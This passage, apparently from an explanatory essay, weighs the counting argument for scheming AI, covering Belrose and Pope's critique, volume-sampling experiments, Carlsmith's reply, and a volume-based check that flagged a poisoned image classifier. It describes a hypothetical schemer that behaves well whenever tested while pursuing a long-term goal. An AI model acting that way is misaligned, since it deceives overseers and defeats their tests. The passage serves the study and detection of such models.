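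Nobody knows either figure. Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a network stores its goal separately, so that one goal could be swapped for another without changing anything else. If they are right, the calculation doesn't describe real networks.

The sampling experiments bear on step 4, which infers what training produces from what is common among possible networks. The closer P_SGD is to P_random, the safer that step is, provided that "more" means more volume. The close match found by Mingard and colleagues supports the step, while the width theorem and the errors that gradient descent avoids in Pakman and colleagues' tests count against it. If the volume hypothesis holds, whether training produces a schemer depends on whether schemers have more volume, so evidence for the hypothesis doesn't by itself make scheming less likely.

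The experiments don't test for scheming, because their networks classify images or fill in tables and have no long-term goals. The standard way of comparing functions also couldn't distinguish an honest model from a schemer that behaves well whenever someone tests it, since both give the same answers. Mingard and colleagues would count the two as one function. For the same reason, networks' success on new test data is weaker evidence against schemers than against memorisers, which fail such tests.

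Carlsmith responded to Belrose and Pope that some of his arguments don't depend on counting. For example, a model might pick up a long-term goal early in training and only later become capable enough to see that performing well would serve it. Whether this happens depends on the order in which training builds a model's abilities. Random draws have no such order, so experiments with them can't settle the question. Developers also usually train agents from a language model that has already learned a great deal, so the relevant comparison would be with random changes to that model.

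The poisoned image classifier comes closest to a measurement of hidden bad behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose detected its smaller volume even on training images where it behaved just like the normal network, and they hope such estimates will one day help detect scheming. The hidden behaviour reduced the network's volume because it took extra description. But the poisoned network had to get a whole set of separate images wrong, which is a lot to store. A schemer might need only a short general rule, so its volume could be much larger.
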